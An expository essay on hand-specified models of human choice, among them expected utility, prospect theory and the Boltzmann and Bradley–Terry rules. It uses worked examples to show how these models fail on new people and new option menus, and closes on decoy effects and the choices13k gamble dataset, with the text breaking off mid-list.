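# Fixed models of human preference and how they fail on new people and new contexts

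## Fixed models of human choice and what it means for them to fail

A human model, or choice model, is a rule that gives the probability of each choice from a person's preferences and the options on offer. Economists use these rules to forecast demand, psychologists use them to make theories of decision testable, and engineers build them into machines that anticipate or assist people. Most of the familiar rules are hand-specified, meaning that a researcher chooses the functional form in advance and estimates at most a few numbers, the parameters, from data. Examples include expected utility, prospect theory, the Boltzmann rule and the Bradley–Terry rule. AI developers also depend on such rules, because a system can learn from people's judgements only by assuming something about how those judgements relate to what people want. A rule that suits one group of people and one set of problems may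 not suit others.

### Predicting choices and inferring preferences

Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, distinguish two uses of a human model. A forward model predicts what people will do from what they want and believe. McFadden used one in 1974 to forecast demand for BART, then a new rapid transit system in the San Francisco Bay Area. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2023) cites that forecast as an example of predicting behaviour under a change that has not happened yet. An inverse model infers people's goals from their observed choices. This is reward inference, which researchers call inverse reinforcement learning when the data are sequences of actions.

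The two uses differ in whether anyone can check the results directly. Forecasters can compare predicted ridership with later passenger counts, but nobody can observe a person's true preferences in the same way. A wrong model of human choice may therefore predict the recorded actions well and still lead to the wrong values, as Steinhardt and Evans argue.

Ho and Griffiths want a forward model to be accurate in a given setting and to generalise, meaning that it applies wherever an engineer needs a prediction. They say the field has tended to achieve one by sacrificing the other. Expected utility theory generalises easily, because once the utilities are known they determine every new decision, but people violate it. The catalogue of heuristics and biases that psychologists began compiling in the 1970s describes particular situations better, but it gives little guidance on which heuristic will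 dominate in a new one.

### The standard formulas

The simplest rule ranks a gamble by its expected value, the average payoff weighted by probability:

EV = Σ pᵢxᵢ

An even chance of winning or losing $100 has an expected value of zero, exactly like $0 for certain. Most people nonetheless prefer the certain $0, as Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, note. Expected utility theory makes room for this by replacing each payoff with its subjective value u(x):

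EU = Σ pᵢu(xᵢ)

If u flattens out as payoffs grow, the person is risk averse. The probabilities enter as they stand.

Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, altered both halves of that product. In their theory people value gains and losses measured from a reference point, usually what they have now, and not final wealth. The value function is

v(x) = x^α for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^α for losses.

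(The theory allows losses an exponent of their own, but the two estimates came out the same.) An exponent below 1 means diminishing sensitivity: the step from $10 to $20 matters more than the step from $110 to $120. The number λ is loss aversion, the factor by which a loss outweighs an equal gain. People also act on distorted probabilities:

w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ)

When γ is below 1, the formula overweights small probabilities and underweights moderate and high ones. The formula for losses is the same, with δ in place of γ.

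The 1992 version is called cumulative prospect theory because of how it weights the prizes in a gamble with several of them. The weight on a gain is w(the chance of doing at least that well) minus w(the chance of doing better). Tversky and Kahneman illustrate this with a die roll in which the player receives the number rolled in dollars if it is even and pays that amount if it is odd. Each face has a probability of 0.167, but with their estimate of γ, the weights are 0.239 for the $6 prize, 0.097 for the $4 prize and 0.085 for the $2 prize, so the largest gain has nearly three times the weight of the smallest.

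Their estimates came from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who each attended three one-hour sessions. A computer showed a gamble beside seven sure amounts, then beside seven more closely spaced ones. The gamble's cash equivalent was the midpoint between the lowest amount the student accepted and the highest amount the student rejected. Six further problems set gains against losses, and two more involved only gains. The median parameters were α = 0.88, λ = 2.25, γ = 0.61 and δ = 0.69. The students earned a flat $25 regardless of their choices, though Tversky and Kahneman point to other experiments in which the main patterns held with real stakes.

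Each of these formulas produces a value for an option, which is not yet a probability of choosing it. The Boltzmann rule supplies the missing step:

P(i) = exp(βVᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βVⱼ)

Here V is the value of an option and β measures consistency. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and when β is large the person almost always picks the option with the highest value. The Boltzmann rule is a form of the Luce rule, which gives each option a positive strength and a probability of being chosen equal to its share of the total strength. In the Boltzmann rule, that strength is exp(βV). Ho and Griffiths write the choice probability under expected utility as proportional to exp(Σ pᵢu(xᵢ)), and under prospect theory they replace pᵢ with the weighted probability. Both formulas absorb β into the scale of the utilities, because we can infer only the product of β and the utilities from choices alone.

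With just two options, A and B, dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(βV_A) gives the Bradley–Terry rule:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(V_A − V_B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in scores, so adding ten points to both scores leaves it unchanged. The Boltzmann rule also implies independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under the rule, the odds of A against B are exp(β(V_A − V_B)), which don't depend on any third option. Real choices, however, often shift with what else is on offer.

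### One gamble worked through

A bet with an even chance of winning $150 or losing $100 has an expected value of +$25, so a person who followed expected value would accept it. The calculation with the 1992 medians is as follows.

- Values before loss aversion: 150^0.88 = 82.22 and 100^0.88 = 57.54.
- Weight on the gain: 0.5^0.61 = 0.655, and (0.655 + 0.655)^(1/0.61) = 1.558, so w(0.5) = 0.421.
- Weight on the loss: 0.5^0.69 = 0.620, and (0.620 + 0.620)^(1/0.69) = 1.365, so w(0.5) = 0.454.
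- Gain side: 0.421 × 82.22 ≈ 34.58. Loss side before loss aversion: 0.454 × 57.54 ≈ 26.12.
- Total: 34.58 − 2.25 × 26.12 ≈ −24.2.

Declining has a value of zero, so the model predicts refusal. Now suppose a second group for whom losses weigh only 1.2 times as much as gains, with everything else unchanged. The total becomes 34.58 − 1.2 × 26.12 ≈ +3.2, and the model predicts acceptance. The prediction switches at a loss aversion of about 1.32. Under the Boltzmann rule, with β set at 0.1 for illustration, the model predicts that the first group accepts about 8% of the time and the second about 58%.

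A parameter such as 2.25 also means little outside its formula. Tversky and Kahneman asked their students how large a gain would make an even chance of losing $100 acceptable, and the median answer was $202. If people valued money linearly and weighted outcomes by their stated probabilities, this would imply a loss aversion of 2.02. In the full formula, with the other parameters at their medians, it implies about 1.72, and the published 2.25 would require a gain of about $274. Some mismatch on any one problem is unsurprising, because one set of parameters has to fit 64 of them. But a researcher who uses 2.25 in a different model is no longer describing the same people.

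### Wrong parameter, wrong form, missing variable

In the example, using 2.25 for people whose loss aversion is 1.2 is a parameter error. The model's form is right, and a researcher with enough data from these people could estimate the correct value. If nobody collects that data, the parameter stays fixed and the forecasts are still wrong.

A model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters gives the true relation between preferences and choices. Skalse and Abate, in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list the most common models of human behaviour in that field as optimality, Boltzmann rationality and causal entropy maximisation (a relative of the Boltzmann rule for sequences of actions). They think the true relationship between human preferences and behaviour is much more complex than any of these.

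A wrong functional form is one source of misspecification, and one of the experiments in the 1992 paper demonstrates it without committing to any particular utility function. Tversky and Kahneman offered 156 money managers bets on the next day's change in the Dow Jones index. In the first problem one option paid $25,000 whatever happened. The other paid $25,000 if the index rose by less than 30 points or fell, nothing if it rose by 30 to 35, and $75,000 if it rose by more. The second problem was identical except that both options now paid nothing in the case of a rise below 30 or a fall. Under expected utility that case contributes the same amount to both options in each problem, so it cancels, and what remains is a single comparison:

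u(25,000) × [P(30 to 35) + P(above 35)] against u(0) × P(30 to 35) + u(75,000) × P(above 35)

Anyone who takes the sure $25,000 in the first problem should therefore take the $25,000 option in the second. But 68% of the managers took the sure amount in the first problem, 77% took the riskier option in the second, and 53% did both. No utility function or set of beliefs about the index can reproduce that pair of choices, so more data or better estimation would not help.

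A missing variable is harder to detect from within the model. The formulas above take payoffs and probabilities as input, yet people choose differently when a researcher describes the same problem as losses instead of gains. They would also rather bet on an urn with equal numbers of red and green balls than on one with unknown proportions. Tversky and Kahneman acknowledged that no formal theory of framing existed, and applied their valuation rule only after the person had settled on a representation of the problem.

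The missing variable can also be the person choosing. Suppose everyone in a population follows prospect theory exactly, with β = 0.1, but half have a loss aversion of 2.25 and half 1.2. About 33% of them would accept the 150/100 gamble. A model that gives everyone the same loss aversion, about 1.59, can match that figure exactly. But it fails on an even chance of winning or losing $300, predicting that 1% will accept when nearly 7% would, almost all of them from the less loss-averse half.

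### New problems and new people

New conditions can differ from those a model was fitted on in two ways. In a problem shift, the options are different, but people would respond to any given option as before. In a response shift, people respond differently to the same options because the population or the setting has changed. Statisticians call these covariate shift and model shift. Andrews and colleagues use the same terms and measure the effect of either shift by the transfer error, the average prediction error of a model fitted on one population or dataset and tested on another.

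Their stylised example has three groups of people. The first group values an even chance of $10 or nothing at $3, and the second group values the same lottery at $4. The third group faces a new lottery, a 10% chance of $20 and otherwise $10, and values it at $11. A researcher fits two models to the first group alone. One is expected utility with a power function, the other a decision tree, a learning algorithm that sorts cases into bins and predicts a constant for each. Both reproduce the $3 perfectly. Both also predict $3 for the second group and miss by a dollar, since nothing about the first group could have revealed that the second would answer differently. On the new lottery they part ways. The tree, having seen only one case, still predicts $3. Expected utility gives about $10.90. (The paper prints 0.64 for the curvature parameter; solving the formula gives 0.42, and the prediction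 hardly moves.)

So structure helps a model predict choices on new problems, but it does not help with new people. In the 150/100 gamble, a model with exactly the right form predicts the wrong choice if it assumes a loss aversion of 2.25 and the new people have a loss aversion of 1.2. This change is a pure response shift. Populations do differ in this way, including from country to country.

A model's structure helps with new problems when it is right, or nearly right, as in the stylised example. The cash equivalents that Tversky and Kahneman collected show what happens when the structure is wrong. The table lists their five gambles that offer a chance of winning $100 and otherwise pay nothing. Expected utility with a power function u(x) = x^a has one free parameter, the exponent a, and for each row some value of a fits the median answer exactly.

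| Chance of $100 | Median cash equivalent | Exponent that fits this row | Prediction with exponent 0.68 | Prediction of prospect theory, 1992 medians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $14 | 1.52 | $1.20 | $10.00 |
| 25% | $25 | 1.00 | $13.00 | $24.60 |
| 50% | $36 | 0.68 | $36.00 | $37.40 |
| 75% | $52 | 0.44 | $65.40 | $52.60 |
| 95% | $78 | 0.21 | $92.70 | $76.90 |

A researcher who asked these students only about even chances would have estimated an exponent of 0.68, with a perfect fit, and concluded that they are moderately risk averse. That model predicts they would pay about a quarter of the expected value for a 5% chance, but they pay almost three times the expected value. A researcher who asked only about 5% chances would have estimated an exponent above 1 and called them risk seeking. Neither would have made an estimation error, and a larger sample would only have made each more confident.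 The students did not change between rows, so this is purely a problem shift. When a model is misspecified, the best fit depends on which problems the data cover, and a good fit on those problems is not evidence that the model fits others.

The economists Andrews, Chen and Tecchio (2025) make this point more generally in *The purpose of an estimator is what it does*. They treat misspecification as the norm in models that have more facts to match than parameters. In such models, two estimation methods converge to different numbers rather than to one true number at different speeds. Likewise, the 0.68 and 0.21 in the table estimate different quantities, and there is no good way within expected utility to say which is the students' real attitude to risk.

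The problem has also misled published research. Walasek and Stewart reported in 2015 that loss aversion can vanish or even reverse depending on the range of gains and losses people have recently seen, which would be a striking response shift. André and de Langhe (2021), in *No Evidence for Loss Aversion Disappearance and Reversal in Walasek and Stewart*, attributed the pattern to the original study's use of different lotteries to estimate loss aversion in different conditions. On their reading, the apparent change in people's loss aversion came from the change in lotteries. Researchers still dispute whether the participants' attitudes also changed.

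Prospect theory does much better than expected utility in the last column of the table, but its parameters came from the same students and largely from the same kinds of gamble, so the match is little evidence of how well the theory would predict for other people or other kinds of gamble. Tversky and Kahneman thought their formula unlikely to be accurate in detail, and suspected that decision weights vary with the wording of a gamble and with the number, spacing and size of its outcomes. They cited some evidence that the weighting curve bends more sharply when outcomes lie far apart. If so, a γ estimated on closely spaced prizes would be inaccurate for widely spaced ones.

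## Choices that depend on the other options on offer

Expected utility and prospect theory both give an option a value that doesn't depend on what else the person could have chosen. Under the Boltzmann rule, the odds of choosing A over B are then the same on every menu, because the two probabilities share a denominator that cancels in their ratio. This property, called independence of irrelevant alternatives, means that a new option must reduce the share of every existing option by the same proportion. If three options have shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, and a fourth takes 20% of all choices, the first three must fall to 48%, 24% and 8%.

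The property greatly reduces the data an analyst needs. With n options, n − 1 numbers determine the choice probabilities on every menu, so an analyst can estimate them on one menu and predict choices from any other. Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2019), in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data*, warn that these predictions could be very wrong if the property does not hold.

### The red bus and the blue bus

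Suppose a traveller can drive or take a red bus, and both take equally long. In Bierlaire's teaching slides, *Nested logit models*, travel time alone determines the value of each option, so the logit rule gives each a probability of one half. If the operator adds a blue bus that differs from the red one only in colour, the rule predicts one third for each option. But the blue bus gives a traveller who drove half the time no reason to drive less, so one would expect the car to keep its half and the buses to share the rest.

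| | Car | Red bus | Blue bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected choices, two options | 50% | 50% | – |
| Expected choices, three options | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Prediction for three options, scores fitted on two | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Prediction for two options, scores fitted on three | 67% | 33% | – |

Refitting the scores does not help. To fit the three-option menu, the car's score (with β absorbed) must exceed each bus's by ln 2, or about 0.69, but with that gap the model predicts that two thirds of travellers will drive when only the red bus runs. No set of scores fits both menus, so the model is misspecified. Anyone inferring preferences from these choices would conclude that travellers like cars and buses equally if only the red bus was running, or that they clearly prefer cars if both buses were.

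The Boltzmann rule is a random utility model, in which each option has a fixed value plus some random noise, and the person picks the option with the highest total. According to the manual for the statistics package Stata, independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the noise to be independent across options. The rule gets the two buses wrong because their noise is not independent, since someone who feels like taking a bus today would be happy with either. The nested logit model lets options in the same group share some of their noise, but the analyst has to choose the groups beforehand.

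Differences in taste between people can produce the same pattern. If half the population always drives and the other half always takes a bus, the shares are again one half, one quarter and one quarter, even though nobody's preferences depend on the menu. So a violation in pooled data doesn't show that any individual values an option differently when the other options change.

### Similarity, attraction and compromise

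Psychologists and marketing researchers have concentrated on three ways a third option changes the choice between two others. *Not Just for Consumers* (Trueblood et al., 2013) explains them with a cheap car of poor quality and an expensive one of higher quality. For illustration, let car A score 8 for economy and 4 for quality, and car B 4 for economy and 8 for quality.

| Effect | Third car (economy, quality) | What happens | Assumption violated |
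|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 4.2, 7.8: nearly a copy of B | It takes buyers mainly from B, so A gains relative to B | Independence of irrelevant alternatives |
| Attraction | 7, 3: worse than A on both scores, but more economical than B | A's share rises, though hardly anyone buys the third car | Regularity, and therefore independence of irrelevant alternatives |
| Compromise | 2, 10: more extreme than B | B becomes the middle option and gains relative to A | Independence of irrelevant alternatives, and also regularity if B's share of all purchases rises |

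Regularity is the weaker requirement that adding an option cannot make any existing option more likely to be chosen. Every random utility model satisfies it, because a new option can only displace whichever option would otherwise have had the highest utility. The similarity effect, of which the blue bus is the extreme case, is therefore compatible with stable values and correlated noise. The attraction effect violates regularity, so no mixture of people with different stable tastes could produce it. According to *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* (2025), Luce observed in 1977 that regularity was the only axiom of rational choice that no data had yet contradicted. Huber, Payne and Puto reported the attraction effect in 1982.

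One proposed explanation is that people judge a trade-off by comparing it with others among the available options. Suppose three cars get 25, 35 and 36 miles per gallon and cost $25,000, $35,000 and $42,000. The second car costs $1,000 more than the first for each extra mile per gallon, while the third costs $7,000 more than the second for one extra mile per gallon, so the third makes the second look like good value. People can only make this calculation when both attributes are given as numbers, and researchers have since argued over whether the attraction effect also occurs only then.

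### How far the attraction effect extends

Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, suspected that the attraction effect depended on the numerical tables used in most experiments. In one of their tests, 791 people chose between a 73% chance of $12 and a 28% chance of $33. Some also saw a decoy, a 28% chance of $30. When the probabilities appeared as numbers, the decoy raised the share choosing the $33 gamble from 21% to 37%. When a shaded wheel showed the same probabilities, the share was 34% without the decoy and 35% with it.

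The result was similar for televisions. When picture quality was given as a rating, adding a poor third set as a decoy raised the share of people choosing the set it resembled from 33% to 57%. When people saw sample images instead, adding the decoy lowered that share from 53% to 35%, a drop just short of statistical significance. A repeat with about 4,000 web users found that the decoy had no effect when they saw images.

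Frederick and his colleagues also ran 19 studies with more natural options. Adding a mouldy orange did not make a sound orange more popular, and the same was true of bruised and sound apples. Across the whole project, they found a significant attraction effect in four of five fully numerical tests, in two of five that combined numbers with pictures or words, and in none of 27 where people could see, taste or otherwise judge at least one attribute without numbers. In *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, Yang and Lynn (2014) tried to produce the effect 91 times and obtained 11 reliable effects, fewer than expected given the statistical power of their studies.

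Simonson replied in *Vices and virtues of misguided replications* that these failures were unsurprising. He argued that a decoy will have little influence if people care much more about something else or do not notice that it is inferior, and that the effect often appears in properly designed studies and in real purchases, particularly where price is an attribute. Huber and colleagues also listed conditions that should weaken the effect, including strong prior preferences between the two main options. A 2021 study of film choices by Trendl and colleagues avoided all of these conditions and found an effect of precisely zero, according to *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making*.

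Brendl, Atasoy and Samson (2023), in *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli*, offer a way to reconcile some of these results by distinguishing visual attributes that people perceive as amounts, such as bottle size, from those with no natural scale, such as colour. In one experiment, about 1,450 people imagined buying olive oil and saw photographs of a big, expensive bottle and a small, cheap one. Adding a second big bottle at the same price but with less oil raised the full big bottle's share from 42.5% to 69.9%, so numbers are not essential to the attraction effect. The effect reversed for options without a natural scale. A logo with badly spaced letters lowered the share of the well-spaced logo in the same typeface from 55% to 46%, and a distorted arrow sign lowered the share of the regular sign in similar colours from 40.3% to 31.5%.

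This reversal, called a repulsion effect, also conflicts with the standard rule, under which an option that almost nobody chooses should barely change the shares of the others. Only two people chose the distorted sign, but with it on offer the competing sign's share rose from 59.7% to 68.5%. This increase violates regularity in favour of the option that the decoy did not resemble.

More recent work suggests that details of the display also matter. In *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*, Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025) fixed their design before collecting data, then asked people to choose apartments described by numbers or graphs. The attraction effect was robust, but its strength depended on the order of the options and on whether the display was numerical or graphical. Graphs still represent amounts, so we can infer little from this result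 about choices between films or scarves. Numerical displays do not always produce an attraction effect either. Hasan and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Liu and Trueblood in which people chose between tasks differing in difficulty and length, and numerical displays produced a weak repulsion effect.

Studies outside the classic design often find a modest effect. Castillo replicated it in a laboratory experiment on risky choice with real incentives, but found it smaller than earlier reports suggested. Crosetto and Gaudeul (2016) measured it in money and found that people preferred the favoured product until it cost 8% more than its competitor. In the grocery-shopping experiments of *Impact of choice set complexity on decoy effects*, both attraction and compromise effects shrank as the number of products rose from three to nine.

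A researcher could add a fixed bonus to the Boltzmann rule for any option that clearly beats another on the menu. The bonus would improve predictions for the olive oil and worsen them for the logos. This is a reason to estimate from data how one option influences another instead of assuming a fixed effect.

### Learning how options affect each other

Seshadri and colleagues built a model that does this, the context-dependent random utility model. They start from the most general case, in which an option can have a different value on every menu, and break that value into layers:

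- the option's own value;
- an adjustment for each other option present;
- a further adjustment for each pair of other options, and so on up to the full menu.

Keeping only the first layer gives the Boltzmann rule. Keeping all of them allows any pattern of choice whatever, but needs (n − 2)2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1 parameters. The context-dependent model stops after the second layer. Its formula for the probability of choosing x from a menu M is

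P(x | M) = exp(Σ u_xz) / Σ_y exp(Σ u_yz)

In each inner sum, z runs over the other options on the menu. The term u_xz is the amount by which the presence of z raises or lowers the score of x. An option's own value no longer has a separate symbol, because the formula can represent a good option as one that lowers the scores of all its rivals. If each option lowers all its rivals' scores equally, the formula reduces to the Boltzmann rule.

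For n options, the model has n(n − 1) − 1 free parameters. With six options that is 29, compared with 5 for the Boltzmann rule and 129 for the fully general model. With ten options, the figures are 89, 9 and 4,097.

The bus example needs only one kind of adjustment: each bus lowers the other's score by 0.69, and every other term is zero. When the only options are the car and the red bus, both score zero and each has a probability of one half. When all three are available, the car still scores zero and each bus scores −0.69. The exponentials of these scores are 1, 0.5 and 0.5, so the probabilities are one half for the car and one quarter for each bus.

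Seshadri and colleagues give a more extreme example. On a menu of a, b and c, a person chooses a 80% of the time and the others 10% each. The Boltzmann rule then has to predict that a beats b 89% of the time when only those two are available. The context-dependent model can match the same three-way choices while giving a just 11% against b. It does so with the following terms:

| | Effect of a | Effect of b | Effect of c |
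|---|---|---|---|
| On a | – | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| On b | 2.784 | – | −3.477 |
| On c | 2.784 | −3.477 | – |

When a and b are the only options, a scores 0.693 and b scores 2.784, so b is usually chosen. Adding c raises a's score to 1.386 and lowers b's to −0.693.

With this flexibility, the three-way choices alone fit any result between a and b equally well. Seshadri and colleagues prove that choices from menus of a single size cannot determine the terms, no matter how many choices the analyst collects. Pairwise comparisons alone therefore cannot show how a third option would change them. Observing choices from every menu of two different sizes is enough to determine the terms, provided that at least one size is neither two nor the full set.

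Because the Boltzmann rule is a special case, the model also provides a test of independence of irrelevant alternatives. The analyst fits both models by maximum likelihood and computes

D = −2 ln(L_Boltzmann / L_context)

where each L is the highest probability that the model can give to the observed choices. If the property holds, D follows a chi-squared distribution with n(n − 2) degrees of freedom in large samples, so an unusually large D is evidence against it. In simulations with six options, the test wrongly rejected the property slightly less than 5% of the time, as intended. A similar test against the fully general model raised far too many false alarms unless the sample was large.

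Seshadri and colleagues applied the model to two surveys of travel around the San Francisco Bay Area, with 5,029 choices of how to commute and 3,157 of how to reach a shopping centre. The test rejected independence of irrelevant alternatives with a p-value of 10⁻⁷. On the 20% of choices held back from fitting, the context-dependent model predicted better than the Boltzmann rule and mixtures of several Boltzmann rules, which allow for groups of travellers with different tastes. The best versions had fewer free parameters because they calculate every u_xz from two short lists of numbers for each option, one for how it responds to other options and one for how it affects them.

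These results show that the simple rule fits the surveys poorly, but they are weaker evidence that the menu changes what people want, because nobody assigned the travellers their menus at random. People without a car differ from car owners in where they live and what they earn, and the pairwise terms can reflect those differences rather than an effect of the menu. If they do, the model might predict new trips by similar people well and still be wrong about what happens when a city withdraws a bus route.

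The model also did well on 3,355 sets of three nature photographs, where people picked the image least like the other two. This is little evidence about preferences, because the task itself makes the answer depend on the other options. A beach is the odd one out when shown with two mountains, but not when shown with a mountain and another beach.

The model has no term for an option that was missing from the data used to fit it, because its parameters belong to particular options and not to features such as price or travel time. Its terms also may not carry over when the same options appear in another form. In the experiment with the $12 and $33 gambles, the model matches people's choices from the numerical display only if the decoy raises the $33 gamble's score by about 0.77 relative to the $12 gamble's, compared with about 0.03 for the shaded wheel. A model fitted on the first display would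 predict a substantial attraction effect on the second, where Frederick and colleagues found none.

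## A context-dependent model learned from 9,831 gambles

Unlike the model of Seshadri and colleagues, a model of gambles can predict choices between options that were missing from its data, because its input is the short list of payoffs and probabilities that fully describes each gamble. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021), Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues used this property to compare families of theories on what was then the largest experiment on risky choice.

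### The experiment

Each problem was a choice between two gambles, such as $16 for certain or a 60% chance of $1 and otherwise $44, $48 or $50. The study covers 9,831 such problems. Influential earlier papers had relied on a few dozen, and the largest previous dataset had fewer than 300.

Bourgin and colleagues describe how the group collected the data, now public as choices13k. The group recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and gathered 242,879 judgements on 13,006 problems. The problems were drawn at random from about 100,000 generated by computer, so few were designed to expose a known bias. Each person worked through 20 problems. In 16 of these, they learned after each choice what both gambles had paid. About 16 people answered each problem. The researchers dropped anyone who chose the same side of the screen more than 80% of the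 time.

Participants earned $0.75 plus a bonus of 10% of one randomly drawn reward, or no bonus if that reward was negative. The fitted models include loss aversion, even though under this rule someone who cared only about the bonus had no reason to prefer a sure $0 to a gamble that might lose $50.

The models predicted the share of choices going to each gamble. Peterson and colleagues fitted each model on about 9,000 problems, tested it on the remaining 1,000 or so, and averaged the results over 50 runs. They measured mean squared error, the average squared gap between predicted and observed shares. They also reported accuracy, which here means the proportion of problems on which the model predicted the majority's choice.

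### From expected utility to full context dependence

Peterson and colleagues kept the structure of each classic theory but replaced its curves with neural networks, which can represent curves of almost any shape, and fitted them to the data. This let them separate errors in a theory's curves from errors in its structure. If expected utility with the best possible utility curve still predicts worse than a less restricted theory, changing the curve will not close the gap.

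The theories form a series, each lifting a restriction of the one before.

| Model | What it can learn | Restriction lifted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Only how consistently people choose | – | – |
| Learned expected utility | A curve for payoffs | Payoffs count at face value | 81.41% |
| Learned prospect theory | Curves for payoffs and probabilities | Probabilities count at face value | 82.33% |
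| Value-based | Any function of one gamble's payoffs and probabilities | A gamble's value is a weighted sum over its outcomes | – |
| Context-dependent | Any function of both gambles together | Each gamble has a value of its own | 84.81% |

The learned utility curve looked much like the ones economists had designed by hand, with diminishing sensitivity and an asymmetry between gains and losses, but it predicted choices better than all of them after training on a quarter of the data. The learned weighting curve also predicted better than the hand-designed ones, after training on a fifth of the data. It overweighted medium and low probabilities, but much less than applications of prospect theory usually find. Peterson and colleagues attribute this partly to their wider range of problems.

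They also fitted the 1992 version, cumulative prospect theory, which did better than the simpler original on small samples and slightly worse on large ones. The cumulative version weights outcomes by rank, whereas the original weights each one separately, so the cumulative version can never value a gamble above one that stochastically dominates it. One gamble stochastically dominates another if it has at least as good a chance of reaching every payoff level and a better chance of reaching some.

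People do sometimes choose the dominated gamble. Erev, Ert and colleagues, in *From Anomalies to Forecasts*, cite an experiment with these two:

- Gamble A pays 96 with probability 0.90, 14 with probability 0.05 and 12 with probability 0.05.
- Gamble B pays 96 with probability 0.85, 90 with probability 0.05 and 12 with probability 0.10.

A dominates B, yet 73% of people chose B. With the 1992 median parameters, separate weighting gives A a value of 42.0 and B a value of 44.9, because B's small chance of winning 90 gets a disproportionately large weight. Cumulative weighting gives A a value of 42.2 and B a value of 41.9.

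The size of the dataset probably explains the reversal. With a few hundred problems, assuming that people never violate dominance is roughly right and keeps the fitted curves from following noise. With thousands, a model can learn where people do violate it, and the assumption makes predictions worse. Peterson and colleagues suggest that the cumulative theory became popular because past samples were small.

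The value-based model drops the weighted sum, and this reduced error by more than the move from learned expected utility to learned prospect theory had. It still gives each gamble a single score, which stays the same whichever gamble it is compared with. Suppose people prefer A to B 70% of the time and B to C 70% of the time. The odds multiply, so the model must predict that they prefer A to C about 84% of the time.

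The context-dependent network drops that requirement, and moving to it brought the largest improvement of any step. Each problem has only two gambles, so context here means that how people see one gamble depends on the other. In two problems from Erev and colleagues, one gamble paid 6 if an event with a probability of one half occurred, and otherwise nothing. When the alternative paid 8 on the same event, 98% of choices went to the alternative. When the alternative paid 9, but only if the event did *not* occur, its share was 84%. A model that values each gamble separately, and gives more money a higher value, cannot predict that an even chance of 9 will be less popular than an even chance of 8 when the other gamble is the same. The 9 was less attractive because people who chose it would see, about half the time, that the other gamble would have paid.

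That example depends on which payoffs coincide. Peterson and colleagues looked for simpler influences by letting the payoff and weighting curves vary with selected information. Predictions barely improved when the value of a payoff could depend on the other payoffs in the same gamble. The error fell markedly when it could depend on the payoffs of both gambles, and only a little more when the weighting curve could also depend on the probabilities in both. So people still seem to multiply payoffs by probabilities, roughly as in the classic theories, but how much a payoff matters to them depends on the payoffs in the other gamble.

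The study also tested 21 well-known theories of risky choice. None outperformed prospect theory, although several include some effect of context, so adding just any form of context dependence is not enough to improve on it.

### A mixture of classic theories

The unrestricted network's predictions are hard to explain, and it easily overfits small datasets. Peterson and colleagues therefore looked at the problems where it had the greatest advantage. In many of them, either every outcome of one gamble was worse than every outcome of the other, or people had to weigh likely losses against high uncertainty.

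They then built what they call a mixture of theories. It has two utility curves, u₁ and u₂, and two weighting curves, w₁ and w₂. For each problem, the value of a gamble is

V = Σ [a·u₁(xᵢ) + (1 − a)·u₂(xᵢ)] × [b·w₁(pᵢ) + (1 − b)·w₂(pᵢ)]

The mixing weights a and b lie between 0 and 1. Two small networks take both gambles as input and set these weights for each problem. Training fits the curves and the networks together. After training, one utility curve treated gains and losses symmetrically and the other showed loss aversion. One weighting curve was a straight line, and the other overweighted low probabilities much as prospect theory describes.

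The model can predict either acceptance or refusal of an even chance of winning $150 or losing $100, depending on how much weight each utility curve gets. Suppose, for simplicity, that probabilities are taken at face value and both curves are straight lines, except that the loss-averse one multiplies losses by 2.25. The bet is worth 75 − 50 = +25 on the symmetric curve and 75 − 112.5 = −37.5 on the loss-averse one. With equal weights, it is worth −6.25, so the model predicts that the person will prefer a sure zero. If the loss-averse curve gets less than 40% of the weight, the model predicts acceptance. The same person can therefore be strongly loss averse in one problem and hardly at all in another, whereas prospect theory has to use the same degree of loss aversion for both. The best predictors of which utility curve applied were the largest payoff, the smallest payoff and how widely the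 payoffs varied.

The mixture has a special rule for problems in which every outcome of one gamble is worse than every outcome of the other. This rule ignores the values and predicts one fixed probability, learned from the data, that people choose the worse gamble. The logistic rule works poorly on these problems because it uses only the difference in value. It treats a certain $11 against a certain $10 as a close call, though the better choice is obvious.

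The mixture reached 84.15% accuracy, and its squared error was as low as the unrestricted network's. It also needed less data. A version whose mixing networks received only the payoffs, not the probabilities, did about as well.

These figures all describe groups, and pooled choices can seem to depend on context even when each person's values are fixed, as with the car and the buses. To test the model on individuals, Peterson and colleagues took the mixture fitted to the whole group, adjusted its parameters to some of each participant's choices, and predicted that person's other choices. The mean squared error was 0.058, compared with 0.063 for the best standard form of prospect theory adjusted the same way. Because the mixture still predicts better, differences between people are unlikely to explain all of the context effect. But the advantage is small, since the typical error (the square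 root of the mean squared error) falls only from about 25 percentage points to 24.

### BEAST and learning from little data

Before choices13k, the most successful model of these choices was built by hand. Erev and colleagues set out to explain 14 known departures from maximising expected value, some of which point in opposite directions. For instance, people tend to overweight rare events when they only read a description, but underweight them when they learn from experience. When offered 3 for certain or an 80% chance of 4, 42% chose the gamble before getting any feedback and 65% chose it after repeated feedback, although the description had not changed.

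Their model, Best Estimate and Sampling Tools, or BEAST, has no utility curve and no weighting curve. It assumes that people prefer gamble A to gamble B when

[BEV_A − BEV_B] + [ST_A − ST_B] + e > 0

BEV is the person's best estimate of a gamble's expected value, ST is the average of a few outcomes that the person imagines, and e is random noise. People may imagine outcomes in four ways:

- drawing them with their true probabilities, which favours the gamble that more often turns out better and so avoids regret;
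- drawing them as if all were equally likely;
- attending mainly to whether the payoff is a gain or a loss;
- assuming the worst.

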